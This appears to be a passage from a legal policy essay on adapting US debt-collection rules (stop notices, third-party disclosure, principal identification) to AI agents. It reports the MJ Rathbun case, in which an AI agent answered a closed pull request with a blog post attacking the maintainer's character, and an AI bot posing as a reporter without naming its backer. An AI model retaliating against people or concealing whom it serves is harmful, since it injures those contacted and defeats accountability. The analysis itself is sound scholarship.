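California has chosen a different remedy, which is to help customers get from a chatbot to a person. Its law on customer service chatbots, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep the total waiting time under an hour. The full text is in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

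This right would have helped Ben, who had to reach an employee before anyone at ProCollect confirmed that he had settled his dispute. A stop notice would have ended the calls but left the false debt on ProCollect's books. But AB 1609 probably wouldn't have covered him, because it concerns customer service for the sale or delivery of goods and services, and few collection agencies come close to its size threshold.

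The programmers had the opposite problem, because they had been sent compliments they hadn't asked for. None of them wanted to wait 15 minutes to speak to someone at Sage. A right to speak to a human means more contact, and under the appointment option the company calls the person back. The business also has to pay staff to answer, which is a good reason to limit the right to large companies with customers. Blocking an address costs almost nothing, so even a hobbyist who runs one agent can honour a stop notice.

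California's AB 1609 requires a company to let customers ask for a human on every platform where it provides customer service. The company meets this duty if customers can ask through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". A stop rule with the same wording would improve on the FDCPA's stop notice, because it would cover "leave me alone", "take me off your list" and van Rossum's single word. It would also prevent operators from accepting refusals only through a web form that few people find. One weakness of AB 1609 is that only public prosecutors can enforce it.

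### The free speech objection

US law protects the right to speak, and a stop notice uses state power to silence a speaker. Harrison considers the right to end all communication a shortcoming of the FDCPA. She argues that the Act could fail strict scrutiny, the demanding test courts apply to laws that single out speech by its content, and possibly also the milder test for commercial speech.

The best answer to the objection that a right to stop contact violates free speech is *Rowan v. Post Office Department*, a 1970 case about the postal law on unwanted advertisements. Under that law, recipients could have the Post Office order a sender to stop mailing them. Mail-order businesses and mailing-list brokers argued that these orders violated their freedom of speech, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that nobody has a right to press "even 'good' ideas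 on an unwilling recipient".

The Court considered it important that the householder made the decision. The law was aimed at sexually provocative advertising, but it let the recipient alone decide what was provocative. Burger accepted that someone could use it to block a dry goods catalogue. This breadth made the law safer because no official had to decide which mail was acceptable. A stop notice for AI agents would work the same way. The government would enforce the refusal without judging whether the agent's message was commercial, religious or personal.

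*Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) shows the risk of making exceptions. In 2015 Congress amended the TCPA's restriction on automated calls to exempt calls made solely to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the United States. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls argued that Congress could not favour debt collection over political speech. Six justices agreed that the exemption was unconstitutional, but seven voted to strike out only the exemption and keep the restriction, so the consultants still could not make their calls.

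*Barr* arguably lends some support to Harrison, whose article appeared a few weeks before the decision. The FDCPA's stop notice applies only to speech about debts, and a court that applied the reasoning in *Barr* to its full extent might ask why Congress singled out that subject. The leading opinion tried to prevent this by adding that the decision was not meant to affect ordinary economic regulation. Harrison's objection is hard to dismiss entirely, but it is stronger against laws in which Congress chooses which speech to favour than against laws that let the recipient decide whether contact continues.

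A stop rule for AI agents would be easier to defend in court than the FDCPA if it covered messages on every subject. Legislatures often exempt political campaigns and would be tempted to do so here, but *Barr* suggests that a court might strike down that exemption. It would be prudent for the law to state that if a court strikes down any exception, the rest of the law should remain in force.

A stop notice to an AI agent also restricts less speech than it might appear to, because the principal can still write personally. This matters most for messages sent outside the home, such as to a council member's official inbox, because the Court in *Rowan* relied heavily on the privacy of the home. If a resident's agent has sent the council member twenty messages about a pothole, it seems reasonable to let the council member refuse further messages from the agent. It would be much harder to justify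 letting the council member refuse all further letters from the resident.

### Whether silence leads to lawsuits

A more practical objection is that a creditor who can't talk to a borrower has fewer options, and one is to sue. The borrower may then face court costs and a judgment instead of a repayment plan. Harrison recounts a related argument the FCC made in 2016, that people who can't be reached about debts to the government may keep accumulating them.

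The incentive is plausible, but the CFPB's survey can't show how often it operates. About 15 per cent of people contacted about a debt said that a creditor or collector had sued them in the past year. The CFPB didn't report whether they were the same people who had asked for contact to stop. Even if they were, the number of debts could explain it:

| | One debt | Several debts |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for contact to stop | 29 per cent | 47 per cent |
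| Were sued | 6 per cent | 14 per cent with two to four debts, 35 per cent with five or more |

People with more debts were more likely both to send a notice asking a collector to stop contacting them and to be sued, so notices and lawsuits would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other. A useful study would compare borrowers with similar debts at the same collector who had and hadn't sent a notice.

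The objection should be strongest for large debts, where a lawsuit is worth its cost, and weak for a balance like Ben's $266. AI may change that by making court papers cheaper to prepare, which would make lawsuits over small sums more attractive to creditors whether or not the borrower had asked them to stop contact. Only 26 per cent of the people who said they had been sued attended their hearing, and a defendant who doesn't attend usually loses.

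Regulation F also lets borrowers refuse only some kinds of contact, which can avoid the problem. A borrower who dreads the phone can refuse calls and still receive letters, which might include an offer to settle. An AI agent that receives a stop notice could mention this option in its single confirmation, as long as it uses one neutral sentence and treats silence as a refusal of all contact.

The objection doesn't apply to many AI agents. Sage had no legal claim against van Rossum, and neither does an agent have one against the strangers it sells insurance to, invites to conferences or asks to fill in surveys. If such an agent can't write to someone, its principal loses an opportunity, but the recipient doesn't miss anything they wanted.

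### When a landlord tells a tenant's agent to stop

A stop right could seriously harm the principal if the recipient had power over them. Suppose a tenant asks her AI assistant to get her leaking ceiling fixed. The assistant emails the landlord, follows up two days later and then writes again with photographs. The landlord replies, "Stop contacting me."

If the FDCPA's rule applied, a tenant's AI assistant would have to stop contacting a landlord who sent a written notice telling it to stop. It could still tell the landlord that the tenant intended to use a remedy, such as a complaint to the housing inspector, but it could not report that a leak had spread to the bedroom. In many US states, a landlord's duty to make repairs begins only when the tenant has reported the problem. The landlord could therefore use the notice to avoid learning about defects that he would have to fix.

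Congress did not face this difficulty with the FDCPA, because the Act gives the right to stop contact only to borrowers, who are the weaker party. Collectors have no such right against borrowers, and must even respond when a borrower disputes a debt in writing. A rule that lets recipients stop contact from any AI agent will sometimes give that right to the stronger party, so regulators cannot assume that the recipient is the one who needs protection.

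The landlord has a fair complaint if the assistant writes six times a day, but limits on frequency can deal with that. He can also reasonably choose the channel, for example by asking for repair requests through his maintenance website instead of by text. This resembles Regulation F's right to refuse one medium, except that he would have to leave at least one workable channel open, and an emergency such as a burst pipe would justify using another.

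It is harder to say whether a landlord could insist that a tenant write to him herself rather than through an AI assistant. For most tenants this would be a minor nuisance, and it would spare him from dealing with software that can keep sending messages indefinitely. But a tenant who is disabled or speaks little English may be unable to write without the assistant. It would be safer to let the landlord choose where the messages go but not who drafts them.

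The exception should depend on whether the recipient owes the principal something that requires communication. A landlord owes repairs, an employer owes wages and an airline may owe a refund, so none of them should be able to end contact about those obligations by telling an agent to stop. They could still refuse messages about anything else. An operator could abuse the exception by inventing an obligation, so the agent should have to name the lease, job or booking it is writing about. Van Rossum owed AI Village's agents nothing, so his one-word reply should have been enough to end contact.

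## Keeping the matter from other people

Section 1692c(b) of the FDCPA restricts whom, besides the borrower, a collector may talk to about the debt. Unlike the restriction on contacting the borrower after a stop notice, this one applies from the first call, without any request from the borrower.

### Who may hear about a debt

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lists six parties with whom a collector may discuss a debt: the consumer, the consumer's lawyer, the creditor, the creditor's lawyer, the collector's own lawyer and, where other law allows it, a credit reporting agency. To discuss the debt with anyone else, the collector generally needs a court's permission or the consumer's prior consent, given directly to the collector. Narrow exceptions allow a collector to contact others to enforce a court judgment or find out where the consumer lives.

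In this section of the Act, "consumer" includes the borrower's spouse or guardian, a parent if the borrower is a minor, and the executor or administrator of the borrower's estate. All of them except the spouse have some legal responsibility for the borrower's affairs. The statute gives no reason for including spouses, but a likely one is that couples tend to share a letterbox and a budget, so a ban on discussing the debt with a spouse would be hard to obey and would often fail to keep it secret.

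Because a spouse counts as the consumer, the limits on contact hours protect her too, and it seems she could send a stop notice. But counting as the consumer doesn't make her liable for the debt. Woggerman's *AI Agents Calling Third Parties and Associated Risks* describes a discussion among compliance professionals in the collection industry. One of them had met an AI vendor who was keen to run campaigns of calls to borrowers' spouses, which alarmed the group. Woggerman explains that a collector may tell a spouse about a debt but may not ask her to pay it unless she is liable, for example because she co-signed the loan. Woggerman asks whether an AI agent could reliably tell the difference.

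The vendor's idea shows how cheap calls can change the effect of an exception. Letting a collector speak to a husband who happens to answer the phone does limited harm, but calling every borrower's spouse uses the same exception to pressure borrowers at home. Rules for other AI agents should omit the spouse exception, because people may especially want to keep a clinic appointment or a meeting with a divorce lawyer from their spouse.

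### Asking a neighbour where someone lives

Section 1692b lets a collector ask other people for a borrower's "location information": their home address, home phone number or workplace. Suppose a collector, Dana Reyes, has lost track of a borrower, Maria Ortiz, and rings Ortiz's neighbour. Reyes must give her own name and say that she is confirming or correcting location information about Ortiz. She may not mention a debt, and she may name her employer only if the neighbour expressly asks.

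Reyes may speak to that neighbour only once, unless the neighbour asks her to call again or she reasonably believes that the first answer was wrong or incomplete and that the neighbour can now correct or complete it. If she writes instead, she may not use a postcard, and nothing in the letter or on the envelope may show that she works in debt collection. Once she knows that Ortiz has a lawyer for this debt and can easily find the lawyer's details, she must ask the lawyer instead of the neighbours.

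The employer's name needs special treatment because it can reveal the debt. If Reyes works for "National Debt Recovery", a neighbour who hears that name can guess why she is calling. But a caller who asks where a woman lives and won't name her own employer sounds like a stalker or a fraudster, and a careful neighbour would hang up. Congress compromised by letting the collector give the name only if the neighbour asks for it, so a neighbour who asks can still learn about the debt.

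The limit of one conversation applies to each person contacted, so it doesn't stop a collector from ringing everyone in the street. An employee would rarely do that, but an AI agent could call forty neighbours in a few minutes. All forty would then know that somebody was looking for Maria Ortiz, even if none of them heard about a debt. An AI agent therefore needs a limit on how many bystanders it may ask about one person, perhaps three before an employee has to approve any more.

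An AI agent also can't identify itself the way Reyes can, because "This is Eve" gives the neighbour nothing to check. It would be more useful for the agent to say that it is an automated caller and name an employee who can answer questions, neither of which reveals a debt.

### A voicemail that anyone might play

The FDCPA bars collectors from making calls "without meaningful disclosure of the caller's identity", except when they are seeking location information. A collector that leaves its identity out of a voicemail may break this rule, but one that identifies itself fully may break the ban on disclosure to other people if the borrower's flatmate plays the message. The same conflict arises for any AI agent whose principal has a revealing name, such as an addiction clinic or a bankruptcy lawyer.

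The CFPB's *Debt Collection Rule FAQs* explain how Regulation F resolves the conflict with a "limited-content message". This is a voicemail for the consumer that must contain four things:

- a business name that doesn't indicate that the caller collects debts
- a request to reply
- the name of at least one natural person whom the consumer can contact
- a phone number for the reply.

The collector may add a greeting, the date and time, suggested times to call back, and a statement that any of the company's representatives can help. It may add nothing else. An AI agent working for a collector could leave this message:

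> "Hello. This message is from Northfield Services. Please call Dana Reyes or any of our other representatives at 555-0142. It is 2:15 p.m. on Tuesday, December 8."

A flatmate who plays this message learns that a company wants a call back. The message conveys nothing about a debt, so the CFPB treats it as an attempt to communicate rather than a communication, and the ban on telling other people doesn't apply. The CFPB also accepts that such a message meets the duty to disclose the caller's identity. Ortiz can learn that Northfield collects debts once she calls back and confirms who she is.

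The message names Reyes because the rule requires it to name a natural person. "Please call Eve" would not qualify if Eve were software. The agent also shouldn't claim to be Reyes, because that would be false. If a state required AI callers to announce that they are AI, the announcement would take the message outside the CFPB's approved wording, even though it reveals nothing about a debt. The CFPB could fix this by adding an AI notice to the optional content.

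The approved wording has other limits. It covers only voicemail, so a collector that texts the same words loses the guarantee, though the text may still be lawful if it conveys nothing about a debt. A collector named "National Debt Recovery" needs a more neutral business name, which it can't use if state law requires it to give its registered name. The CFPB doesn't hold a collector responsible if someone looks up the neutral name and discovers what the company does. That was reasonable in 2021, when listeners had to look up the name themselves, but it will protect borrowers less if phones begin to look up every unfamiliar caller and display the result.

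A more basic objection is that a scammer could leave the same voicemail. The borrower hears an unfamiliar company name and a request to call, and has good reason to ignore the message. Confidentiality makes honest callers harder to recognise, so a person who calls back needs a way to check the company before giving personal details.

### When an email, text or call reaches the wrong person

A voicemail can leave the debt out, but an email about a repayment plan can't. Regulation F deals with this by specifying how a collector should choose an address. A collector that follows the procedures, and documents that it did, can use the Act's defence for honest mistakes if someone else reads the message. The CFPB approves several sources:

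| Source of the address or number | What the collector must also establish |
|---|---|
| The borrower used the email address to write to the collector about the debt | The borrower hasn't since opted out |
| The borrower agreed directly to emails about the debt at that address | The borrower hasn't withdrawn consent |
| The creditor supplied the email address | The borrower gave it to the creditor, which used it for the account and then gave at least 35 days' notice to opt out; the address isn't on an employer's or other private domain |
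| The previous collector used the email address | An earlier collector obtained it by one of the routes above, and the borrower didn't opt out |
| The borrower texted the collector about the debt, or agreed to texts | Within the past 60 days, the borrower has texted or consented again, or a database has shown that the number still belongs to the borrower |

The creditor's notice must warn that anyone else with access to the address may see the emails. The collector also loses this protection if it keeps using an address after anyone tells it that a message sent there reached the wrong person.

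These procedures depend on where an address came from, which software can record and an examiner can check. They would suit a company agent that contacts customers. An agent that finds addresses online could not follow them, because the recipient never gave the address to anyone connected with the agent. That is a good reason to keep private information out of a first message to a stranger.

Phone calls are harder because the caller has to find out who has answered before explaining the call. Woggerman, describing this from the collector's side, says most people hang up when the caller asks for something like a date of birth but can't yet say why. She suggests first offering a small piece of information, such as part of the address, to show that the caller knows the borrower. This may work, but if the number now belongs to someone else, the agent has given a stranger some of the borrower's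 personal data. A caller could instead invite the person to call back on a number published on the company's website. Woggerman recommends starting with AI agents that only answer incoming calls, because people who have chosen to call are more willing to prove who they are.

The most reliable protection is to withhold all information about the debt from the model until the borrower has confirmed her identity, because an agent can't be talked into revealing a balance it has never received. The software that places the call would give the model only the borrower's name, a neutral company name and a callback number. A separate program would check the answers to the identity questions and then release the account details. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar idea, using controls outside the generative model to limit an agent's privileges, as one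 of the main cybersecurity challenges for companies that provide agents.

Testers who pose as borrowers could also pose as bystanders, to check that the protection works. One might claim to be the borrower's brother and to handle her money. Another might say, "She's told me all about it, how much is left?" Even a small failure rate matters when a company's agents place 2.5 million debt calls a month, as Altur's do. To use invented rates, if one call in ten reached a bystander and the agents mentioned the debt in 1 per cent of those calls, 2,500 people a month would learn about someone else's debt. If an agent revealed nothing in 300 independent test calls, a regulator could be about 95 per cent confident that the agent's failure rate in similar calls was below 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 calls without a failure.

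### Whether sending the conversation to a developer is a disclosure

Many voice agents run on a model that another company hosts. When a borrower speaks to one, the software sends her words, and usually some account details, to that company's servers. That company isn't among the six parties with whom a collector may discuss a debt. The closest precedent concerns companies that print letters for collectors.

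Richard Hunstein owed a hospital for his son's treatment. The hospital passed the debt to a collection agency, Preferred Collection, which hired a mail vendor named Compumail to send him a letter. Preferred gave Compumail the names of Hunstein, his son and the hospital, along with the balance and the fact that the debt was for the son's treatment. Hunstein sued, arguing that Preferred had told an outsider about his debt.

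In *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection and Management Services, Inc.* (2021), three Eleventh Circuit judges agreed that Hunstein had a case against a debt collector that had sent details of his debt to Compumail, a mailing company. Preferred, the collector, argued that the ban on contacting third parties about a debt covers only messages that demand payment. The judges pointed out that a collector would never demand payment from a credit reporting agency or a creditor's lawyer, so on Preferred's reading Congress would have had no reason to exempt them. They acknowledged that their ruling could force collectors to bring a lot of work in-house at great cost. They also doubted that it would do much for privacy, since companies like Compumail probably don't read the data or care about it.

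The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, later observed that consumers had rarely sued over mail vendors before this ruling. Soon after the ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court clarified in a case about credit files that a person can't sue in federal court merely because a company broke a statute, but must have suffered a concrete harm. A court can check whether an intangible harm is concrete by comparing it with harms for which people could traditionally sue. The three judges replaced their opinion in October 2021 and reached the same result, but this time one of them dissented.

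In *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection and Management Services, Inc.* (2022), the full Eleventh Circuit threw the case out by eight votes to four. Hunstein had compared his injury to the public disclosure of private facts, a traditional ground for suing. The majority replied that public disclosure requires publicity, meaning the information reaches the public or is sure to. His lawyer had conceded that the complaint didn't allege that anyone at Compumail had "read or perceived" the information. The court concluded that Hunstein was no worse off and that it had no power to hear his claim. The Seventh Circuit took the same approach in the nearly identical *Nabozny v. Optio Sols., LLC* (2024).

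*Hunstein* therefore ended without a binding answer on whether the Act bars a collector from giving a vendor details of a debt. State courts don't have to apply the federal test for standing, and some have ruled on that question. Randy Hopkins sued a collector in New Jersey over its use of a letter vendor, and in May 2025 an appeals court rejected his reading of the Act as "uncritically literal". It held that Congress had not meant to regulate this kind of disclosure, though its opinion isn't a precedent for other cases. The law firm Orrick (2025) reported another New Jersey appellate ruling, which called the transfer "an internal step" and limited the ban to communications whose main purpose is to induce payment. That limit is hard to reconcile with the list of exempt parties, for the reason the three judges gave in *Hunstein*.

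New Jersey's supreme court declined to hear the case in April 2026. In *Application for an Extension of Time*, Hopkins (2026) argued that the published federal decisions on the ban's meaning consistently support him. Justice Alito gave him until 8 August 2026 to file a petition (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Hopkins v. Convergent Outsourcing, Inc*, 2026).

A borrower who sued in federal court because a collector had sent her conversation to a model developer would probably lose, as Hunstein did. Her case would be a little stronger if the developer's staff had read the transcript, since Hunstein couldn't show that anyone had read his information. But the Eleventh Circuit also required publicity, and disclosure to a few employees doesn't normally meet that requirement.

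The case for treating the sharing of data with a model developer as a disclosure is still stronger than it was for letters. Compumail received a fixed set of details to put in a form letter, while a model developer receives whatever the borrower says, which may include why she lost her job or what illness she has. Depending on its contract, the developer may store the conversation, let staff review it or use it for training. A strict ban on this sharing would push collectors towards running models on their own computers. That would protect borrowers from the developer but could leave their data with a small agency that has worse security.

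A sensible rule would exempt a developer that uses the conversation only to run the agent, deletes it soon afterward, and does not train on it or share it. The same conditions should apply to anyone else who receives the data, because an agent can send it to more places than a letter vendor would. For example, an agent that searches the web for "Maria Ortiz unpaid hospital bill" discloses the debt to the search company. Nannini and colleagues conclude that under EU law a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of its agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A regulator could use that inventory to see everyone who might learn about a debt.

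### When the borrower's own AI agent calls the collector

Suppose Ortiz asks an assistant like Gemini to call Northfield and find out how much she owes. The Act lists who may be told about a debt, and the assistant isn't on the list. It isn't a lawyer, guardian or executor. Guardians and executors get their authority from the law, while the assistant gets its authority from a phone setting.

If the assistant is Ortiz's tool, though, Northfield is in effect talking to Ortiz. The company that runs the assistant may store the call, but Ortiz chose that company, so it would be unfair to blame Northfield for the disclosure. But Northfield can't tell whose tool the assistant is. Ortiz's former husband could set one up, give it her date of birth and have it ask for her balance.

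Northfield should therefore treat the assistant as a third party until Ortiz confirms that it acts for her. The Act allows the disclosure if she consents directly to the collector. The assistant's statement that she agrees may not count as direct consent, so Northfield shouldn't rely on it. She could instead speak briefly at the start of the call, or log in to Northfield's website and approve the assistant there. A rule should require collectors to accept at least one simple method, so that they can't make consent too difficult for people to bother with.

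Whether Northfield must then stop contacting Ortiz and deal only with her assistant is a separate question. When a borrower has a lawyer for the debt, section 1692c(a)(2) bars a collector from contacting her directly if it knows about the lawyer and knows or can easily find the lawyer's name and address. The collector may contact her again if the lawyer agrees or doesn't respond within a reasonable time. If the borrower contacts the collector herself, the CFPB lets it respond, but after that it must go back to the lawyer.

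Many borrowers would welcome the same right for an AI assistant. Someone who dreads the phone could have software take every call and summarise the important points once a week. But an assistant might misunderstand a deadline or agree to payments its user can't afford, and it can't lose a licence for neglecting professional duties, as a lawyer can. A collector's agent might also learn which arguments get a popular assistant to accept a collector's terms, and use them against thousands of borrowers.

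A borrower should be able to send ordinary contact to an assistant without giving up all direct contact. Northfield would direct its calls and reminders to the assistant but still send Ortiz the written notice about the debt and any warning of a lawsuit. The assistant could negotiate, but an agreement would bind Ortiz only after she approved it herself. The provision for lawyers who don't respond would also work well for assistants. If the assistant stopped answering, perhaps because Ortiz had cancelled her subscription, Northfield could write to her again after a few days.

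### Where the comparison with debt runs out

Congress could write a short ban because it was protecting only information about debts, and the Act defines "debt." A collector that conveys this information to the wrong person breaks the rule whether or not the borrower minds, so no one has to judge how embarrassing a $266 balance is. A collector's AI agent can follow the same rule, and a clinic's agent could too if a legislature extended it to health information.

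An agent with an open-ended task has no such list of secrets. Suppose a man asks his assistant to find him a new job, and it calls his current manager for a reference. It tells her nothing medical or financial, but she now knows that he wants to leave. The same call to a former manager would be harmless. Whether a disclosure is harmful depends on both the fact and the person who hears it, and the assistant may know very little about either.

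The FDCPA also protects only the borrower's privacy, and the borrower is the person the collector calls. An AI personal assistant mostly holds information about its user, and the person it contacts may be exactly the one who shouldn't hear it. It may also know things about other people, such as a friend's illness mentioned in the user's messages. A ban modelled on section 1692c(b) wouldn't protect the user or the friend, because it would cover only information about the person contacted.

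The limited-content message is more useful here than the ban itself. The CFPB listed what collectors may include and excluded everything else, so they don't have to judge which details a flatmate might find revealing. A similar list could govern any AI agent's voicemails and its first words to someone whose identity it hasn't confirmed, whatever the subject. Such a list would not stop the job-hunting assistant, because it meant to reach the manager and is calling to ask for a reference. For conversations like that, a legislature could require the assistant to ask its user before contacting the user's colleagues or family, but it could not list in advance everything a person might want kept from them.

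## Finding out whom the agent acts for

People can't send a stop notice or complain about an eighth call unless they can find out who is responsible for the contact. People contacted by a debt collector usually can, because a collector that wants money must eventually say who should receive it. The comparison with debt collection first fails here, because many AI agents can finish their work without anyone naming the principal.

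### What a debt collector must reveal

Section 1692d(6) of the FDCPA requires collectors to make "meaningful disclosure" of their identity on telephone calls. Federal trial courts have generally read this to require the name of the collection company and the nature of its business, so saying only "This is Dana" is not enough. Under section 1692e(11), a collector must also say in its first communication with a borrower that it is trying to collect a debt and will use any information it obtains for that purpose. In later communications, it must say that it is a debt collector.

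Section 1692g requires a debt collector to send a written notice naming its principal, the creditor. Suppose Northfield Services writes to Maria Ortiz that she owes $1,840 to Calder Capital. She has never heard of Calder, which bought the debt from a hospital. Within thirty days she can ask in writing for the original creditor's name and address, and Northfield must stop collecting until it has sent them. She can then check the claim with the hospital, using the breakdown of interest, fees and payments that Regulation F requires in the notice. The notice must also give a mailing address for disputes, so she knows where to write to tell Northfield to stop contacting her.

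A rule for AI agents could include the same pause. Anyone who received a message could ask whom the agent was acting for, and the agent could send nothing more until it answered, so an agent with no answer would have to stop.

Regulation F is less strict about the names of individual employees. A collector's employee may use an assumed name if she uses it consistently and her employer can readily identify her. "Dana Reyes" may therefore be made up, but this does Ortiz no harm because Northfield is responsible for whatever Reyes does. Calling an AI agent "Eve" can be just as harmless if ProCollect is responsible for what the agent does.

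### Disclosed, unidentified and undisclosed principals

Agency law has long dealt with human agents who conceal whom they work for. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) argues that computer scientists have neglected this "disclosure problem" because their standard model includes only the agent and the person who programs or uses it, not the outsider who deals with the agent.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain how contract law treats that outsider. Suppose a buyer's agent orders 200 chairs from a furniture maker and nobody pays. Whom the furniture maker can hold to the contract depends on what it knew when it made the deal:

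| What the furniture maker knew | Legal term for the buyer | Who is bound by the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was buying for the Harbour Hotel | Disclosed principal | The hotel |
| The agent was buying for a client it wouldn't name | Unidentified principal | The hotel and the agent |
| Nothing suggested that the agent had a client | Undisclosed principal | The hotel and the agent |

A seller that doesn't know who the buyer is can't check whether the buyer can pay, so the law lets the seller rely on the agent for payment. An agent buying 200 chairs for a hotel therefore has a good reason to name the hotel, since otherwise the agent may have to pay for the chairs itself.

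These rules do little for someone who objects to the contact itself. They determine who must keep a bargain, and Guido van Rossum had made no bargain with AI Village. They also depend on a threat to the agent, which works on a human broker but not on software that owns nothing. The furniture maker can protect itself by asking for payment in advance, but the recipient of an unwanted message learns about it only after it arrives.

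Riedl and Desai are not very worried about online shopping because the payment system already identifies buyers. An AI agent that buys a book has to supply a card or account, and a bank either vouches for the buyer or declines the sale. But they acknowledge that this protection is missing where no payment is needed. Reservation bots, for example, book restaurant tables and resell them. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has no card to charge and may not know who was behind the booking. Riedl and Desai also warn that a user could tell an agent to withhold the principal's identity or lie about it, and they suggest that developers train models to disclose it as part of training them to be honest.

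The protections that come with card payments are even less applicable to email, because a stranger can email someone without buying anything. Agency law has other rules on when a principal must pay for harm that an agent causes, but the injured person still has to find the principal.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Many open-source projects were struggling with poor contributions from AI coding tools, so matplotlib required that any new code involve a human who understood the change.

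In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to propose a small performance improvement. Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison 2026). The post ran to about 1,100 words and attacked his character. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 12 February 2026), Shambaugh described the agent as "of unknown ownership".

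Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with software, but he couldn't tell who ran it. With a reader's help, he reconstructed the agent's activity from GitHub's records. It had worked for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. In a later post on The Shamblog, he asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The owner could stay anonymous, but to prove they controlled the agent, they had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

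The agent's own account did not help identify its owner. In one comment, it wrote that it "was deployed by MJ (crabby-rathbun)", giving its own name instead of its owner's.

The operator then came forward anonymously. In a message that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the operator said the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, in a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent did. The operator usually sent it only a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

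Shambaugh considered three explanations:

| Who was behind the post | Shambaugh's odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, without the operator's instruction or approval | 75% | It published long posts too quickly for a person to have written them, and later apologised |
| The agent, with the operator directing or approving the attack | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout the 59 hours, and nobody could verify the operator's story |
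| A person pretending to be an agent, or prompting a chatbot by hand | 5% | One study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

These are the personal estimates of the man the agent attacked, though he argued quite thoroughly against the explanation he favoured. The 59-hour record is good evidence of automation, but an agent acting on orders could have left the same record. The operator's logs might have shown whether it was acting on orders, but the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

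Which of the first two explanations is true matters less for a contact rule than for assigning blame, because in both the same unknown person ran the agent and could have switched it off. Shambaugh puts the combined probability of the two explanations at 95 per cent.

### Where a stop notice could have gone

Suppose Shambaugh had wanted to send a stop notice on the day of the attack. He had several possible addresses, none of them satisfactory:

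| Addressee | What it could have done | The obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Read the notice on GitHub and stop | The operator had left it to handle replies as it liked |
| GitHub | Forward the notice or suspend the account | It controlled only what the agent did on GitHub |
| The model providers | Cut off the customer | Shambaugh didn't know which companies they were, and the operator could switch to another |
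| The OpenClaw project | Very little | People run the software on machines the project doesn't control |
| The operator | Switch the agent off | Nobody knew who it was |

GitHub was probably the best choice. Its terms of service allow an automated account only if a human sets it up, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what it does. GitHub could therefore have passed a notice to that person without telling Shambaugh who it was. This would work less well for an agent that spread its messages across email, social media and phone calls, because no single company could stop them all.

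A stop notice would also have ended only the messages to Shambaugh. It wouldn't have covered the blog post, which was addressed to the public, because a duty to stop contacting someone doesn't prohibit writing about them. To stop posts about him, he would have needed defamation law or GitHub's rules on harassment.

Once the operator had made contact, Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. To make that request, he needed only a way to reach someone who could act on it. Asking operators who want to stay anonymous to provide a point of contact is a much smaller demand than asking for their names.

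### The AI, its operator and its principal

A recipient may want to know whether the caller is an AI, who operates it, and whom it acts for (its principal). Laws and proposals often treat these as one question, but each answer has a different use. Knowing that the caller is an AI helps people decide how far to trust it and whether to ask for a human. The operator can make it stop, and the principal's identity shows whose interests the conversation serves.

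Shambaugh had the first answer but still had nobody to write to. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had none of the three answers when "Michael Chen" emailed him in April 2026. Chen claimed to be a reporter for The Wire by Acutus and asked for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* identified Chen as a bot and reported that a political committee it describes as OpenAI's super PAC appeared to be funding the site. If the email had disclosed only that Chen was an AI, Calvin still couldn't have judged whether a reply would help a news outlet or a political opponent.

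The principal's name matters less in other cases. A shop that gets a stock enquiry from Google's assistant needs to know that Google is calling so it can turn the calls off. It doesn't need the customer's name until the customer wants to reserve an item. A rule that always required the principal's name would make people disclose a good deal of personal information unnecessarily.

Existing laws cover these disclosures unevenly:

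| Law | That the caller is an AI | Who operates it | Whom it serves | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDCPA and Regulation F | No | Yes, the collector | Yes, the creditor | Yes |
| Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act | Yes, unless it is obvious | No | Only in non-binding guidelines | Since August 2026 |
| California's bot law | If the bot would otherwise deceive someone to make a sale or win a vote | No | No | Since July 2019 |
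| Utah's AI disclosure law | In consumer transactions, if the person clearly asks | No | No | Since May 2024 |
| Maine's chatbot law | In trade, if a reasonable consumer might be misled | No | No | Since September 2025 |
| FCC rules on artificial-voice calls | No | Yes, whoever is responsible for initiating the call | Not separately | Yes |

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers are roughly those who develop an AI system and offer it or put it to use under their own name. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The grace period until 2 December, mentioned in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, applied only to machine-readable marks on the output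 of older systems.

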